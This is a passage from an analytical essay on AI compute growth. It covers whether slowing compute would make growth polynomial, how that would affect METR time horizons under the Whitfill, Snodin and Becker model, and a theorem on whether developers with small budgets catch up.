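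Longer lead times would not make growth polynomial. Compute grows 2.2-fold a year, so it takes 2.9 years to rise tenfold. If the next tenfold rise took 3.9 years, the one after it 4.9, and so on, the annual growth factor would drop to 1.8, then 1.6, and keep falling, so growth would no longer be exponential. But the logarithm of compute would rise roughly as the square root of time, so compute would eventually overtake every polynomial.

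A limit on spending would not make growth polynomial either, as long as chips keep getting cheaper. With flat spending, compute would still grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year if computing per dollar kept improving at recent rates. That improvement could slow down, as the growth of transistor density has, although better design has so far kept AI chips improving.

### What polynomial growth would mean for AI capabilities

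Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute. The second equation describes how experiments improve algorithms. In it, β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. If E grows at a constant rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's.

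Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if F is a power law, and it follows that

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which slows after about 2028. AI models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the simple trend.

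If compute grew polynomially, the time horizon would too. For OpenAI, the two have grown at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. If compute switched to cubic growth, starting ten years along the curve, the next three doublings of the time horizon would take about 2.6, 3.3 and 4.1 years, compared with seven months each on METR's original trend. The full equations give a slightly milder slowdown, because algorithms keep improving even when the compute for experiments stays the same.

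The model makes several strong assumptions: training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, the power law continues to hold, and algorithmic progress is limited by compute for experiments rather than by the number or skill of researchers. The last assumption rules out AI models doing research that speeds up progress without more compute. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI models doing research will dramatically accelerate progress by 2030, and equally plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow it.

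The historical data can't show that compute caused the growth in time horizons, since any two series that grow at constant rates will look proportional. Whitfill and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where models in the same family share the same algorithms. A single power law explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, although the largest models did somewhat worse than it predicted. If returns do diminish for the largest models, time horizons will grow more slowly even if compute growth doesn't slow.

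### Would small developers catch up?

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about whether slower growth in compute would help developers with small budgets. They imagine two developers that benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, but only one spends more each year. That developer's compute grows as bᵗ and the other's as aᵗ, where b is larger than a. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

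Every measure with a maximum is meek. On a test scored from 0 to 100, for example, both developers end up close to their best possible score. A measure without a maximum that grows smoothly enough is meek only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That double logarithm increases by only 2.3 when compute grows from 10^10 to 10^100 operations. The length of task a model can complete has no maximum, and if it follows a power law in compute, the richer developer's lead grows forever.

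By the theorem, these categories stay the same if compute grows polynomially, as tᵇ and tᵃ. Since tᵇ equals e to the power b × ln t, polynomial growth is exponential growth with ln t in place of t. Like t, ln t grows without limit, so the gap has the same long-run outcome.

But the gap can take much longer to close when growth is polynomial. Suppose two developers' compute grows as eᵇᵗ and eᵃᵗ, and the gap between them closes after ten years. If their compute instead grows as tᵇ and tᵃ, the gap closes when ln t reaches 10, which takes about 22,000 years. If both powers are five times as high, it closes after about seven years. So we can infer little about any particular decade from a result about the distant future, and the degree of the polynomial matters more than the fact that growth is polynomial.

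The theorem also assumes that the richer developer's compute keeps growing faster than the other's. If the richer developer's spending levelled off, both developers' compute would grow at the same rate, and the ratio between them would stay fixed. On a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, the richer developer's lead would then stay constant instead of widening, as it would under exponential or polynomial growth with b larger than a.
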